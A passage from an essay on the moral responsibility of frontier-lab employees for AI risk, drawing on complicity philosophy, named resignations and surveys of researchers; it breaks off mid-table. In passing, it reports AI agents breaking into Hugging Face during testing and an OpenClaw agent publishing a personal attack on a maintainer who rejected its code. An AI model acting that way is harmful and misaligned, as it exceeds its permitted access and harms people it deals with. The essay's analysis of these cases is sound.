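One safeguard is for employees to write down in advance what would make them leave. The conditions should be about events that a friend outside the company could recognise, without confidential information if possible. "If the company becomes reckless" is useless, because almost nobody thinks their own colleagues are reckless. These are more definite:

- The company releases a model that its own published policy says it should hold back.
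- Managers move the employee from safety research to product work and won't reverse the move within three months.
- A year of entries in the log includes no change that cost the company anything.

Carlsmith did something like this before he joined. Anthropic agreed that he would need its approval only to write about his work there, and could otherwise publish freely if he made clear that he spoke for himself. If he can't do the public writing he wants to do, he will treat that as a strong reason to leave. He also plans to manage his finances so that he can afford to leave. Savings make any such condition more believable, and 80,000 Hours suggested in 2023 that people build up at least six to twelve months' worth.

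One objection is that people will revise their conditions for staying when the time comes. Google dropped its promise on weapons and, by Shaya Zarkesh's account, Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause in certain circumstances. An individual surrounded by persuasive colleagues is unlikely to be much firmer. But some revisions are right. Carlsmith won't promise not to learn things that bring him closer to his colleagues' views, and it would be odd to demand that promise of anyone.

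Karnofsky has a better argument against fixed thresholds. Asked when Anthropic should halt development, he said, speaking only for himself, that he would want no part of an AI that could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. In less clear cases he would ask what a pause could achieve, since it might lead to regulation, or other companies might dismiss it and carry on. He therefore didn't think he could "draw a line in the sand" based on a test result.

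This is reasonable for a company, because a pause might achieve a lot or nothing depending on the politics at the time. It is less persuasive for an employee, who can set conditions about how the employer behaves, such as whether managers break a promise, instead of what a model can do. Whether such a condition is met doesn't depend on how the world would react to a resignation.

Employees can also allow for honest changes of mind without making their conditions for leaving worthless. They could give a dated copy of the conditions to someone with no stake in the company, and agree to revise them only before one is met. Once one is met, they would leave unless that person accepted their reasons for staying. They might still talk that person into agreeing, but this is harder than convincing themselves.

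Employees may also influence the company by telling it their conditions for leaving. Managers have a reason to keep a promise if they know that a valued researcher will leave if it is broken, and a much stronger reason if fifty researchers have written down the same condition.

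## Leaving because one answers for one's own work

Some people who have quit frontier labs think the companies are already doing something wrong, and that anyone who knowingly helps shares responsibility for it. They reject the assumption behind setting conditions for leaving, which is that staying is acceptable until the company breaks one of them.

### The overloaded ferry

Suppose a captain orders a ferry to sail with twice as many passengers as it can safely carry. The ship's engineer knows that the ferry is overloaded and that the passengers haven't noticed, but starts the engine anyway. The order doesn't excuse the engineer, who knows the danger, and neither does the fact that another engineer is waiting on the quay for the job. The engineer shares responsibility for the deaths if the ferry sinks, and has helped to risk the passengers' lives without asking them even if it arrives safely.

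A researcher who trains frontier models may be in the same position. If the lab exposes everyone to a serious risk that the benefits don't justify, a researcher who knows this and keeps working is taking part in a wrong, even if others gave the order and someone else would have taken the job.

This argument depends on the risk being unjustified. William Saunders, who worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years and resigned in early 2024, proposes in his essay *Principles for the AGI Race* that nobody should impose a significant risk on others without overwhelming evidence that it will do more good than harm. Benefits slightly larger than the expected harm wouldn't be enough, because the calculation could easily be wrong, but benefits ten times as large might be. He also wants independent people to check the calculation.

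Some physicists had feared that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. Saunders says that even a 1 in 1,000 chance of doom from that test would probably have been too high. Evan Hubinger's estimate of the chance of doom from AI is more than a hundred times that, although it covers the whole industry over a decade rather than a single decision by Anthropic. An employee who agrees with Hubinger would need an extraordinary argument to meet Saunders's standard, but one who has good grounds for thinking the danger is tiny may meet it easily and isn't knowingly doing anything wrong.

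### Kutz on taking part

Derek Parfit's two gunmen had both already fired, so their case doesn't settle how to judge an employee whose replacement hasn't done anything yet. The philosopher Christopher Kutz offers a more general answer in *Complicity* (2000). One of his main examples is the Allied bombing of Dresden in February 1945, which killed about 25,000 people. Hundreds of crews took part, and the firestorm was burning before many of them dropped their bombs. Almost any one crew could have turned back without saving anyone. If people are responsible only for the difference they make, hardly any of the airmen were responsible for the deaths.

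Kutz thinks this conclusion is absurd. He thinks people who intentionally do their part in a group's action are accountable for that action, however little difference their part makes. An airman who flew reluctantly, knowing the raid would succeed without him, still meant to take part in it.

Staff at a frontier lab intend to build more powerful models together. If that exposes the public to an unjustified risk, Kutz's principle makes them accountable for the exposure, even though none of them intends a catastrophe. The principle also provides a simple reply to employees who say that someone else would do their job, which is that anyone who did would be accountable instead of them.

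The legal philosopher John Gardner disagreed with part of this in *Complicity and Causality* (2007), arguing that an accomplice has to make some causal contribution to what the wrongdoer does. That might excuse a researcher whose work the company never used. It wouldn't excuse most pretraining researchers, because their work contributes to what the company does even if someone else could have done it.

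### Are safety staff complicit too?

Suppose the ferry also has a safety officer who repairs the lifeboats. The repairs would save lives if the ferry sank, but they also help the overloaded ferry to sail if the harbour master won't let a ship leave without working lifeboats. By Kutz's test, a safety officer who wants the ferry to sail, but more safely, is taking part in the voyage. An officer who took the job to keep the ferry in port until half the passengers got off isn't taking part, even though the captain pays them both.

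Safety staff at a lab can be in either position, and they often can't tell which it will be. A team that tests models before release may stop a dangerous launch or may provide the reassurance that allows it. Training methods that make a model easier to control can also make it more useful, as reinforcement learning from human feedback did. So Kutz's principle probably covers many safety researchers as well as the people who train the models.

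It doesn't follow that they should all leave. Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin argue in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) that complicity always counts against an act, but that other reasons can outweigh it. They discuss the refugee camps in Zaire after the Rwandan genocide of 1994. Men who had carried out the genocide controlled the camps and were diverting some of the aid. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières withdrew to avoid helping these men, while other agencies stayed because refugees would have died without their aid.

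A safety researcher can use this defence if their work reduces the danger more than it adds to it by speeding up the company, and if they couldn't do the work as well elsewhere. A pretraining researcher has a much weaker claim to it, because their work creates the danger. They would normally have to show that the risk itself is justified, perhaps by arguing that a less careful rival would otherwise lead.

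### Jacob Coxon's resignation

TIME points out that many of the best-known researchers who have quit with public warnings worked on safety. Jacob Coxon instead spent three years making models more capable. Asked whether he regretted it, he said "definitely", but added that the world had looked very different three years earlier and that he had taken time to grasp the danger.

In the posts announcing his resignation on 8 September 2026, he wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. He said many people at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff had internalized them but had accepted a race because they trusted nobody else to win it. He called this a "hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack". He thought that before trying to solve alignment in a hurry, people should be extraordinarily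 confident that there was no better way.

Queally (2026), drawing on Coxon's interview with the Wall Street Journal, reports that Coxon joined Anthropic because of its reputation for safety and found its efforts earnest. But he concluded that no company could responsibly build AI that outperforms people at a wide range of tasks unless governments intervened or the industry slowed down together. Axios' *Scoop* reports that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he feared it would, because companies under pressure to race "have to cut corners".

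An employee who had decided to leave only if Anthropic broke a promise would therefore have had no reason to resign when Coxon did. Concern about complicity explains Coxon's decision better. If the whole project is an unjustified gamble, it isn't enough for the people working on it to be honest and careful.

Coxon also asked researchers still at the labs whether they wanted to start training a superintelligence "without a rigorous understanding of its mind", and whether they should keep their heads down because it was happening anyway or "take this moment to call for different conditions". Nolan describes this as a call for other employees to follow Coxon's lead. That is a natural reading, since Coxon had just resigned, but employees can call for different conditions without resigning.

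He gave up some money by leaving Anthropic after four months, because its employees start to own their shares after six. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but they would probably lose value if people took his warning seriously and governments cracked down. It is hard to see how he would profit from exaggerating the danger, so his sacrifice is fairly good evidence that he means what he says, though not that he is right.

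**The public reaction.** Coxon's announcement had over 150 million views within two days. Lichtenberg reports that Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" and a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" because he gave no specific examples of negligence that anyone could correct. In the commentary *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) similarly complains that he didn't name a project to shut down, a leader who should resign or a law to pass. She also quotes Ian Krietzberg of Puck News, who said Coxon was "not blowing the whistle" on either company because he revealed no private information about what they were doing.

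Krietzberg is right that Coxon disclosed no specific wrongdoing, but Coxon hadn't claimed to know of any. He did write that a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities might be one of the steps needed to prevent a global race. He also told TIME that the leading companies should at least agree not to speed up recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. Still, Forlini has a point about usefulness, because a regulator can investigate a launch that went ahead despite a bad test result but can't do much with a general report that people at the labs are frightened.

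### Joe Benton's move to METR

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before he publicly explained his reasons. He had planned to write about the decision eventually, but Coxon's resignation made him want to say more straight away. He was about to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates the safety of AI companies' systems.

Benton writes that many of the safety researchers he knows at AI companies want to do what is right for the world but feel trapped. They worry that less conscientious people will take their place if they stop, and that they risk "participating in enormous harm themselves" if they continue. The second worry is about their own actions, so someone could be certain of doing some good by staying and still be complicit.

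Benton resolved this for himself by continuing to work on safety outside the companies, but he doesn't tell his former colleagues what to do. He doubts that governments will find the political will to restrain AI while nobody outside the companies can see what is happening at the frontier. He warns that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. He wants companies to disclose how fast their models are improving, report near-misses as well as accidents, and let outsiders verify that they follow adequate safety rules. METR can help by showing that independent checks are possible.

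He blames competition more than any one company, and gives the public the job of demanding change. But he treats competition as something people can control, writing that "this is technology that we are choosing to build".

Benton's move may change his moral position under Kutz's test even if he runs much the same evaluations as before, because evaluators at METR, unlike those at Anthropic, aren't part of the company's effort to build and release models. They also don't depend on Anthropic for a salary, which should make it easier to report an alarming result. But METR can't stop a launch. If companies start using its assessments to reassure customers and regulators, its staff could end up in much the same position as the officer who repairs the lifeboats.

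### Yoshua Bengio's letter

A month after Coxon's resignation, Yoshua Bengio published an open letter to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". Bengio helped pioneer deep learning, the method behind modern AI. He began by admitting that he had long played down colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the possibility that his life's work might do harm. He calls this motivated reasoning, "believing what I needed to believe" so that he could keep doing work he loved. He used to tell himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that others would find a solution in time. He changed his mind after ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

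This gives today's lab employees good reason to check whether they are deceiving themselves, though it doesn't show that they are. He was an expert with a secure academic career, and he still got it wrong for years. Employees whose income and friendships depend on a lab have even more reason to want the comfortable answer. Shaya Zarkesh noticed the same habit in himself only after he had left Anthropic.

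Bengio says that anyone who truly prioritises safety should leave the labs, though he says he doesn't mean to judge people who stay. He accepts that they have real reasons for staying, above all that they have far more information and resources than the public. But he asks them to consider whether they want to be part of something that "may be pushing humanity towards the brink". He thinks the companies' safety work isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of releasing the next model.

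Bengio can consistently tell people to leave while refusing to judge those who don't, because responsibility for what one does next is different from blame for what one has done. He can think that a researcher should leave now without blaming them for having stayed, particularly since he made a similar mistake himself. He is harder on the chief executives, who have often spoken about the risk "yet have not done enough to address it". He grants that shareholders and competition constrain them, but he also says that everyone in the field, himself included, has long had a choice, so he doesn't think the executives' responsibility cancels anyone else's.

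Bengio is also recruiting for LawZero, the non-profit he launched in Montreal in June 2025. LawZero (2025) describes it as a place to build AI that puts safety ahead of commercial pressures. He writes in his letter that Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it, and that it and similar groups lack time "and people like you". So he has an interest in persuading researchers to leave the labs. His advice may still be right, and he presumably already believed something like it when he founded LawZero. But the claim that LawZero is a better place to work deserves the same caution as any employer's.

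A researcher who joins LawZero will still be building AI. Bengio acknowledged in an interview with Fortune (2026) that even a safe method could be misused "in the wrong hands for political reasons", and gave this as a reason for LawZero to have a strong board. A former lab employee would have to decide whether to trust that board, much as they had to with their company's leaders.

### Earlier departures

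Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. Fortune (2023) quotes him saying that companies shouldn't scale AI up further "until they have understood whether they can control it". He said publicly that Google had acted very responsibly, and he didn't single it out for blame. He told the New York Times that he partly regretted his life's work and consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it. By calling it an excuse, he seemed to admit that it didn't fully satisfy him.

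William Saunders held OpenAI's leaders responsible. He felt that people in power had ignored the changes he proposed. After the crisis of November 2023, he no longer trusted the leadership to act in good faith, and he thought the old board had proved unable to govern. He objected in particular that the chief executive remained the main person deciding whether a model was safe enough to release, and could overrule the company's safety advisers.

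Saunders also worried about his own part. While at OpenAI, he sometimes dreamed about being a physicist on the Manhattan Project who learned of the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki "knowing that I had some small share of the responsibility". He would like to think he would have acted like Joseph Rotblat, who left the project once it was clear that Germany wouldn't get the bomb. Rotblat's departure didn't stop the project, but he had joined to prevent Hitler from having the only bomb and no longer had a reason he thought good enough to stay.

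Jan Leike, who had jointly led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, resigned in May 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". David Robinson made a similar complaint about OpenAI's culture two years later. After resigning, Leike joined Anthropic, so he evidently thought that OpenAI was the problem and that frontier work could be acceptable at a more careful company. Coxon made the same move two years later and decided that frontier work was unacceptable even at a more careful company.

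Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 without accusing anyone by name. In a letter to colleagues he warned that "the world is in peril", and The American Bazaar quotes him as saying that the danger came from a series of connected crises, not just AI. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to "truly let our values govern our actions", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The American Bazaar takes this as a hint that Anthropic's conduct didn't match its public statements. It might be, but "our" includes Sharma, so he could have been describing a failing he shared with his colleagues.

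### Do the careful people leave first?

The first draft of OpenAI's preparedness framework, a set of rules for measuring how dangerous its models are, didn't say whether the company would release a model it knew could endanger humanity. By Saunders's account, a senior executive asked whether people couldn't imagine wanting to release such a model. Saunders and several others argued for a promise not to release models in the two highest categories of risk unless the company could first reduce the danger. OpenAI made that promise. Many, perhaps all, of the people who spoke up have since left.

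Their success is a good argument against leaving. If they leave, there may be nobody left to object the next time executives propose something dangerous. Suppose five of the twelve people reviewing a launch would object to it, and four objections are enough to delay it. If two of the five resign and their replacements don't object, the launch goes ahead on schedule. The two who resigned are no longer complicit, but the public is in more danger than if they had stayed.

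Saunders replies that outside oversight also needs people. If the AI companies hire all the experts, nobody else will understand the technology well enough to take part in decisions about it. He planned to help build that expertise in government or civil society. Organisations like METR are much smaller than the labs, so one more experienced researcher may well make a bigger difference there. But this reply only covers people who leave to do such work, not those who move to another frontier lab or stop working on AI altogether.

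A public resignation can also inform people who did not know how worried staff were. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) say in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* that public attention to the danger surged after Coxon's announcement. Four days later, Dario Amodei called for a slowdown and the heads of three rival companies agreed. Coxon may have contributed to that, but OpenAI's leaders had been giving similar warnings just before he resigned, and the attack on Hugging Face had already alarmed many people.

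Other researchers who resign should expect far less attention than Coxon got, unless they have something more specific to reveal. Lichtenberg notes that Leike's very similar announcement drew 6.1 million views and Sharma's about a million. He attributes Coxon's larger audience mostly to timing, since Americans had turned against data centres during 2026 and were more willing to hear bad news about AI. He also suggests that such a post can spread largely because it is already spreading, whether or not its claims are true.

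Coxon's warning was also more credible because Hubinger, who had stayed, confirmed it. The Next Web thought Hubinger's estimate was newsworthy because Anthropic pays him to work on the problem. If every worried safety researcher had already left, Anthropic could have dismissed Coxon as a disgruntled former employee who had worked there for four months, and nobody inside would have contradicted the company.

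The objection that resignations leave a lab with fewer careful people is therefore strongest for safety staff who can point to decisions they have changed. It is much weaker for someone who trains models, because when a worried pretraining researcher resigns, the company loses a cautious employee but also some of its speed.

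## What surveys and interviews show about how AI workers assign responsibility

Only a tiny share of the people who build AI have quit a frontier lab or defended one in public. Surveys and interviews reach some of the others, though mostly outside the labs. It helps to ask of each study whether its participants think AI could do serious harm, and whom they hold responsible for it. Someone who expects little harm may never have considered who would be responsible. And an engineer who blames the client for a biased hiring tool might assign responsibility for human extinction quite differently.

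### How much harm do AI researchers expect?

In summer 2024 a team at University College London (UCL) emailed a survey to 99,516 people who had recently written papers on AI. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses the 4,260 usable responses, which came from about 4% of those invited. Among respondents, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, while 9% thought the risks were greater. In a 2023 survey of the British public, the corresponding figures were 57% and 28%.

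The 87% combines the 54% who saw more benefits than risks with the 33% who thought they were roughly equal, as reported in Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025). Someone in the second group could think the risks and benefits are both enormous, and so still worry about serious harm. Such people seem to be common. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public.

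The UCL team also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% of the 3,718 answers mentioned existential risk, such as human extinction. Malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%) were more common. The 3% depends partly on how the team sorted the answers, because it had separate categories for alignment and control, superintelligent or sentient AI, unspecified fears about safety, and people losing their agency to machines. Including these brings the total to at most 12%, since one answer could count in several categories.

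Asking people for their biggest worry also doesn't show how likely they think a catastrophe is. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may still name misinformation, which is already happening. An earlier survey asked 2,778 researchers for probabilities, and it made headlines for finding that they saw a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggests that this survey may have been biased towards alarm. O'Donovan and colleagues object that it treated researchers as if they could predict the future, and that the organisation behind it focuses on existential risk. They have a point, but the two results are compatible. A 5% chance of everyone dying would be extremely serious even if nobody named it as their biggest worry.

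Despite its size, the UCL survey provides limited evidence about frontier labs. 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and the rest included government staff as well as people in industry. All respondents answered before reasoning models arrived, and two years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and more than a thousand lab employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

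Lab insiders describe much more worry. Jacob Coxon found broad agreement among colleagues that the industry's course carried serious risks, and Samuel Marks thinks senior staff are generally the most concerned. Both could be right without contradicting the survey. If lab employees made up 2% of respondents and half of them named extinction, they would add only one percentage point to the total.

The industry figures are slightly harder to reconcile with widespread alarm at the labs. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure was consistent across academia and industry. If a tenth of industry respondents worked at frontier labs and half of those named extinction as their main worry, they alone would bring the industry figure to 5%. So either very few lab employees answered, or a smaller share of them named extinction.

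The survey can't test Marks's impression about seniority. A couple of interviewees in *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy* (Nathan and Hyams, 2022) thought that younger researchers were more concerned about catastrophes. But that study covered only 15 people, about half in AI and half in biotechnology. Age also differs from seniority, since a senior researcher at an AI lab may be quite young.

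### Whom do they hold responsible?

Two thirds of the UCL respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' effects on the world. This surprised O'Donovan and colleagues, who note how easily technology developers have blamed users in the past. The result is good evidence that AI researchers don't generally see harm as other people's responsibility. But "the people who create AI systems" could mean engineers, executives or whole companies, so a university researcher could agree with the statement while thinking of someone at OpenAI.

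The British public places more blame on AI companies than on their staff. When YouGov asked who was most to blame for a rogue AI, 55% to 58% of each age group named the AI company. By comparison, 21% of people over 65 and 10% to 14% of those in younger age groups named individual researchers or engineers, and 8% of Britons named government or regulators. Asking researchers a similar question would show whether the two thirds were accepting responsibility themselves or assigning it to their employers.

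Their biggest worries suggest a different emphasis, since nearly a quarter of the answers to UCL's open question mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, all of which happen after a model leaves the lab. O'Donovan and colleagues see some evidence of a "division of moral labour", in which scientists answer for the research and society answers for how people use it. Karanam adds that few respondents described a specific misuse, so it is often unclear whom they had in mind. A researcher who fears criminals most can still think a company shares the blame if it releases a model that criminals can easily abuse.

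*Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025) found that researchers and the public also disagree about who should be responsible for the safe use of AI. In a British survey by the Alan Turing Institute (2023), 41% of the public chose an independent regulator, the most common answer. *Visions, values, voices* also found that researchers want the public involved "downstream, not upstream", which presumably means after the main decisions about what to build. That preference is hard to reconcile with the claim that voters should decide how much risk is acceptable, because voters consulted only at the end can't refuse the technology.

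About half of respondents (51%) agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. The UCL team didn't define AGI, which usually means AI that can do most tasks at least as well as people, and didn't ask when it would arrive. Those who thought AGI was inevitable were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Tech Brew reports that 29% of all respondents wanted this and about 40% were against it.

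But about 5% of the people who thought AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed, so the first group wasn't simply complacent. One explanation is that people who take AGI seriously see more to hope for and more to fear, while those who doubt it tend to worry about hype.

### Passing responsibility along the supply chain

Many engineers admit that AI can do harm but think that preventing it is someone else's job. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (2022), Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers, all but one of them men, from companies, universities and open-source projects. They tended to see AI as the product of a supply chain in which researchers publish a general method, other engineers turn it into a reusable component, and a company builds the component into a product for its clients.

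People near the start of the chain were especially likely to call their work neutral. One compared it to making machines that produce pipe, which a customer then uses for gun barrels. He couldn't see how to prevent the harm when somebody else had made the weapon. An engineer further along the chain built machine translation demos from existing parts. He didn't take full responsibility for the parts because they belonged to an open-source project, and he didn't think it was his job to correct biased translations either. He thought the client who deployed the service had the final responsibility.

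A technical lead near the end of the chain worked for a company that made virtual-reality software for the defence industry. The company could choose its customers, so it had more control over how people used the product. But the technical lead was relieved that programme managers dealt with customers, because this let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects".

Widder and Nafus attribute much of this to modularity, the practice of dividing software into parts so that an engineer can work on one without understanding the rest. Modularity makes large projects manageable, but it also lets an engineer do excellent work without knowing whom the finished product will hurt. The man who built the translation demonstrations seemed to be stating facts as he saw them, not making excuses. Participants could also recognise harm once they stepped outside their role as engineers.

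Frontier labs differ from most of these workplaces because one company may train a model, test it and sell it directly to the public. A pretraining researcher can still pass responsibility to the safety team, which can pass it to the executives. But OpenAI had no client to blame when its agents broke into Hugging Face, because it was still testing them.

The AI professionals interviewed for *Method, Mind, and Morality* blamed data more often than anything else when they discussed the harm AI does to society. The study recruited 44 of them through LinkedIn events and interviewed them in 2021, 2023 or both. Half lived in the United States, a fifth were managers, and at least one worked at a leading AI lab. A participant called Paul said there was "no such thing as bias in an AI", which could only reproduce the bad data it received. Another, Manish, said that developers can't just ignore the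 problem and blame what goes in. He seems right, because somebody has to choose the data.

Participants also thought that other people should make the difficult trade-offs, such as how much accuracy to give up for fairness. Marco, who had a senior job in AI policy, saw his role as explaining the options to others, and said he wouldn't hold either choice against them. Darius expected the industry to keep building bigger models, but said whether that was good or bad was "not for me to judge". But when a government offered Erik's company a project to automate decisions about university scholarships, Erik blocked it because he thought it was a very bad idea.

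Some participants hardly considered serious harm. Sergio said he completely stopped paying attention whenever anyone used words like "catastrophic", and Richard felt he already had his ethics covered. People like them may have no view on who should be responsible for a catastrophe, so describing them as shifting responsibility to someone else would be misleading.

Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, argue that under some arrangements nobody can hold anyone to account for what an AI system does. They reanalysed interviews with 27 AI professionals, of whom 13 had technical backgrounds, 7 had legal backgrounds and 7 had mixed social and technical backgrounds. Unclear or conflicting law was the most common theme, with 38 passages, followed by responsibility spread across several organisations, with 24, and responsibility spread within one organisation, with 23. Because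 these figures count passages rather than people, one interviewee could account for many of them.

Engineers in these interviews described difficulties in assigning responsibility. One said that in ordinary software you can trace a fault to line 300 of a file, but AI is probabilistic, which makes it hard to blame anyone. Another imagined Boeing blaming a supplier for a failure, and suggested that AI developers could similarly say they were just using someone else's component. A computer science professor took a simpler approach, saying that if a dog bites you, you sue its owner. The owner can be responsible without anyone working out why the dog bit, and the same could apply to companies and their models.

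The interviewees rarely mentioned the idea that AI is inevitable or beyond human control. Nguyen and colleagues found it in only 4 passages from the interviews, compared with 27 from the academic papers they reviewed. They suggest that practitioners either don't recognise the idea or take it for granted. When asked directly, half of the UCL survey's respondents agreed that AGI was inevitable, which gives some support to the second explanation.

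Nguyen and colleagues illustrate their argument with OpenClaw, open-source software for running AI agents. An OpenClaw agent proposed a change to a popular programming library, and when a maintainer rejected it, the agent published a personal attack on him. The agent's online identity looked human, and for over a week nobody could identify the person behind it. But somebody had set it running, and a rule requiring operators to register their agents might have solved much of the problem. Nguyen and colleagues accept that accountability can become possible if the arrangements change, which leaves room for Dennis Thompson's proposal to appoint people in advance who must get an organisation's defects fixed.

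Good rules may, though, lead developers to think less about ethics themselves. For *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*, Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2019) interviewed six people at five companies. All six called ethics useful, but none said their development practices took it into account. One, who led development at a small healthcare firm, said the regulations were so strict that he and his colleagues thought about ethics "even less". That might be fine if the regulations cover everything important. Engineers at frontier labs don't have such complete rules, so they can't yet leave ethics to regulators in the same way.

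### Students choosing their first jobs

Students looking for work already use many of the same arguments as AI workers, even though they haven't yet been influenced by years of salary and company culture. Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues (2026) surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States for *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis*. When respondents ranked what mattered to them in a job, pay came first, with an average rank of 2.31, and ethical concerns came last of the six named considerations, at 5.01. Professional development, work-life balance, location and workplace culture ranked in between.

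Students could still care about something they ranked low. The researchers compared each student's stated concerns with the companies they had applied to, and told them about any apparent conflict. Of those with one, 55% said they were now less likely to apply to the company. Saying this in a survey is easier than turning down an offer, but the result suggests that some students would act differently if they knew more.

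A few respondents said managers or lawmakers were responsible, and one hoped for legislation. Many argued that the company would hire someone else if they didn't apply. Among those whose plans hadn't changed, about a fifth said that prestige and salary outweighed their ethical concerns, and about as many said it was impossible to avoid such companies or offered some other moral argument. Abdalla and colleagues classify the explanations of 18% of respondents as moral disengagement, although some of these people may sincerely have thought there was little harm.

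Respondents often needed the money. One would take "an internship from Satan" to avoid becoming homeless, and Canadians in particular described being desperate for any job in computing. Financial need is a serious reason to accept work one dislikes. Frontier researchers with offers from several labs don't have that reason, even if they too say that someone else would take the job.

Respondents appeared to think that their field cared less than they did. For example, 22% were strongly concerned about working for a company that invades people's privacy, but only 1% thought that strong concern best described the view of the field. Abdalla and colleagues conclude that students underestimate how much their peers care. They may be right, but these figures don't show it, because if about a fifth of a field is strongly concerned, respondents can correctly say that strong concern isn't the typical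 view.

The survey also had no questions about catastrophic risks from AI. It covered military work, exploitative working conditions, the environment, privacy and mental health. Its list of big companies included Alphabet and Meta but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The sample was too small to represent computer science students in general.

### What people say in longer conversations

The journalist Jasmine Sun has had long off-the-record conversations with researchers at frontier labs, some of them friends or acquaintances. *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe* (80,000 Hours, 2026) summarises an interview recorded in June 2026 in which she described these conversations. Sun asked the researchers what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old who gets Bs at school. Almost all of them had no idea. They told her it was a scary time and that there might not be many jobs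 left for such a person.

Many of these researchers would probably say in a survey that the benefits of AI outweigh the risks, because they hope it will cure every disease and make everyone rich. Sun's question made them think about somebody who might lose out before then. In response, they also described a harm they thought likely, whereas people answering questions about extinction have to judge something that may never happen.

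Sun found several reasons why they carried on. Some thought the long-term benefits justified the harm along the way. Many believed that someone would build superintelligence regardless, and that working at the frontier was the best way to influence how it turned out. Others wanted to secure a future for themselves and their families in case AI created a "permanent underclass". This last motive is especially troubling because people who expect more harm have more reason to join the companies that may cause it.

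A few influential people in AI told Sun that they didn't much care whether humans stayed in charge. One worried that "the monkeys", meaning people, would still be running things. Asking who should answer for a loss of human control makes little sense to someone who would be happy for AIs to take over. Sun doesn't think this view is common at the labs. Off-the-record remarks are hard to check, and she didn't choose the researchers at random, so her conversations are better evidence that these motives exist than of how common they are.

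Nathan and Hyams also held long conversations with scientists and technologists in universities, companies and civil society. Several preferred to focus on their research and leave policy alone. A senior AI researcher said he would rather live in a world where he didn't have to think about policy, which he found "boring and distressing". Nathan and Hyams call this attitude the "engineering mindset". It may explain some of the silence at the labs, because someone who sees governance as an optional interest doesn't need a view on who is responsible for it.

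A computer scientist in the same study said that AGI developers know someone will have to build institutions to control what they are making, but think it's "somebody else's job". Biotechnology has had similar disputes. A scientist who helped set up an industry body for DNA synthesis had to argue with people who thought a company would bear no responsibility if it sold smallpox to a client who then released it. He also said that biologists weren't desperate to govern themselves but "can't get anyone else to govern us", and the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* could say something similar about AI.

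Interviewees often presented themselves as exceptions who cared about policy when their colleagues did not. Nathan and Hyams suggest that scientists may care more than they admit to one another, or that the study may have attracted people unusually willing to give an opinion. Many of these interviewees had most to say about fields close to their own. One researcher who had seen rules develop for DNA synthesis was amazed that protein design had none. The danger is that the people with the most influence over a technology ignore how to govern it, while the people interested in governing it have no power over it.

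### What a survey of lab staff would need to ask

None of these studies is a representative survey of frontier lab employees, so they can't establish what share of employees expect a catastrophe, or how many of those who do would blame their leaders, the government or themselves.

A better survey would invite employees at random from each lab's full staff list, and an outside organisation would keep the answers from their employers. It would still need a high response rate. Suppose 200 of a lab's 1,000 employees expect a catastrophe. If 20% of them answer but only 10% of their colleagues do, the survey gets 40 responses from worried employees and 80 from everyone else. A third of respondents would then expect a catastrophe, compared with a fifth of all staff.

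The survey should also ask separately who would be to blame for a catastrophe and who should act now to prevent one. An engineer might blame the chief executive for a reckless launch but think that only a government can stop the next one. The survey should ask each person what they are personally responsible for, since it is easy to agree that "the people who create AI systems" should answer for those systems. Results by team and seniority would show whether Marks is right about senior staff.

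Surveys should also ask employees to estimate what percentage of their colleagues share their views. If employees guess too low, publishing the results could change what they do. An engineer who thinks only 5% of colleagues would support a slowdown has little reason to start a petition, but might start one after learning that the true figure is 40%.

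## Whether the justifications are reasons or excuses

A survey of lab employees can record only the reasons they give. An engineer who says "someone else would do it" may have thought hard about who would replace them, or may have settled on the first idea that made it comfortable to stay. Psychologists and economists have studied how people come to feel less responsible for harm, and some of the beliefs they tested resemble what lab employees say.

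### Bandura's eight mechanisms

Albert Bandura, who coined the term "moral disengagement", believed that most people behave decently because they would otherwise condemn themselves. *Selective Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency* (Bandura, 2002) describes eight ways people can avoid this self-condemnation without giving up their principles.

| Mechanism | What the person does | Closest match at the labs |
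|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | Presents the act as serving a good cause | AI will cure diseases, so delay costs lives |
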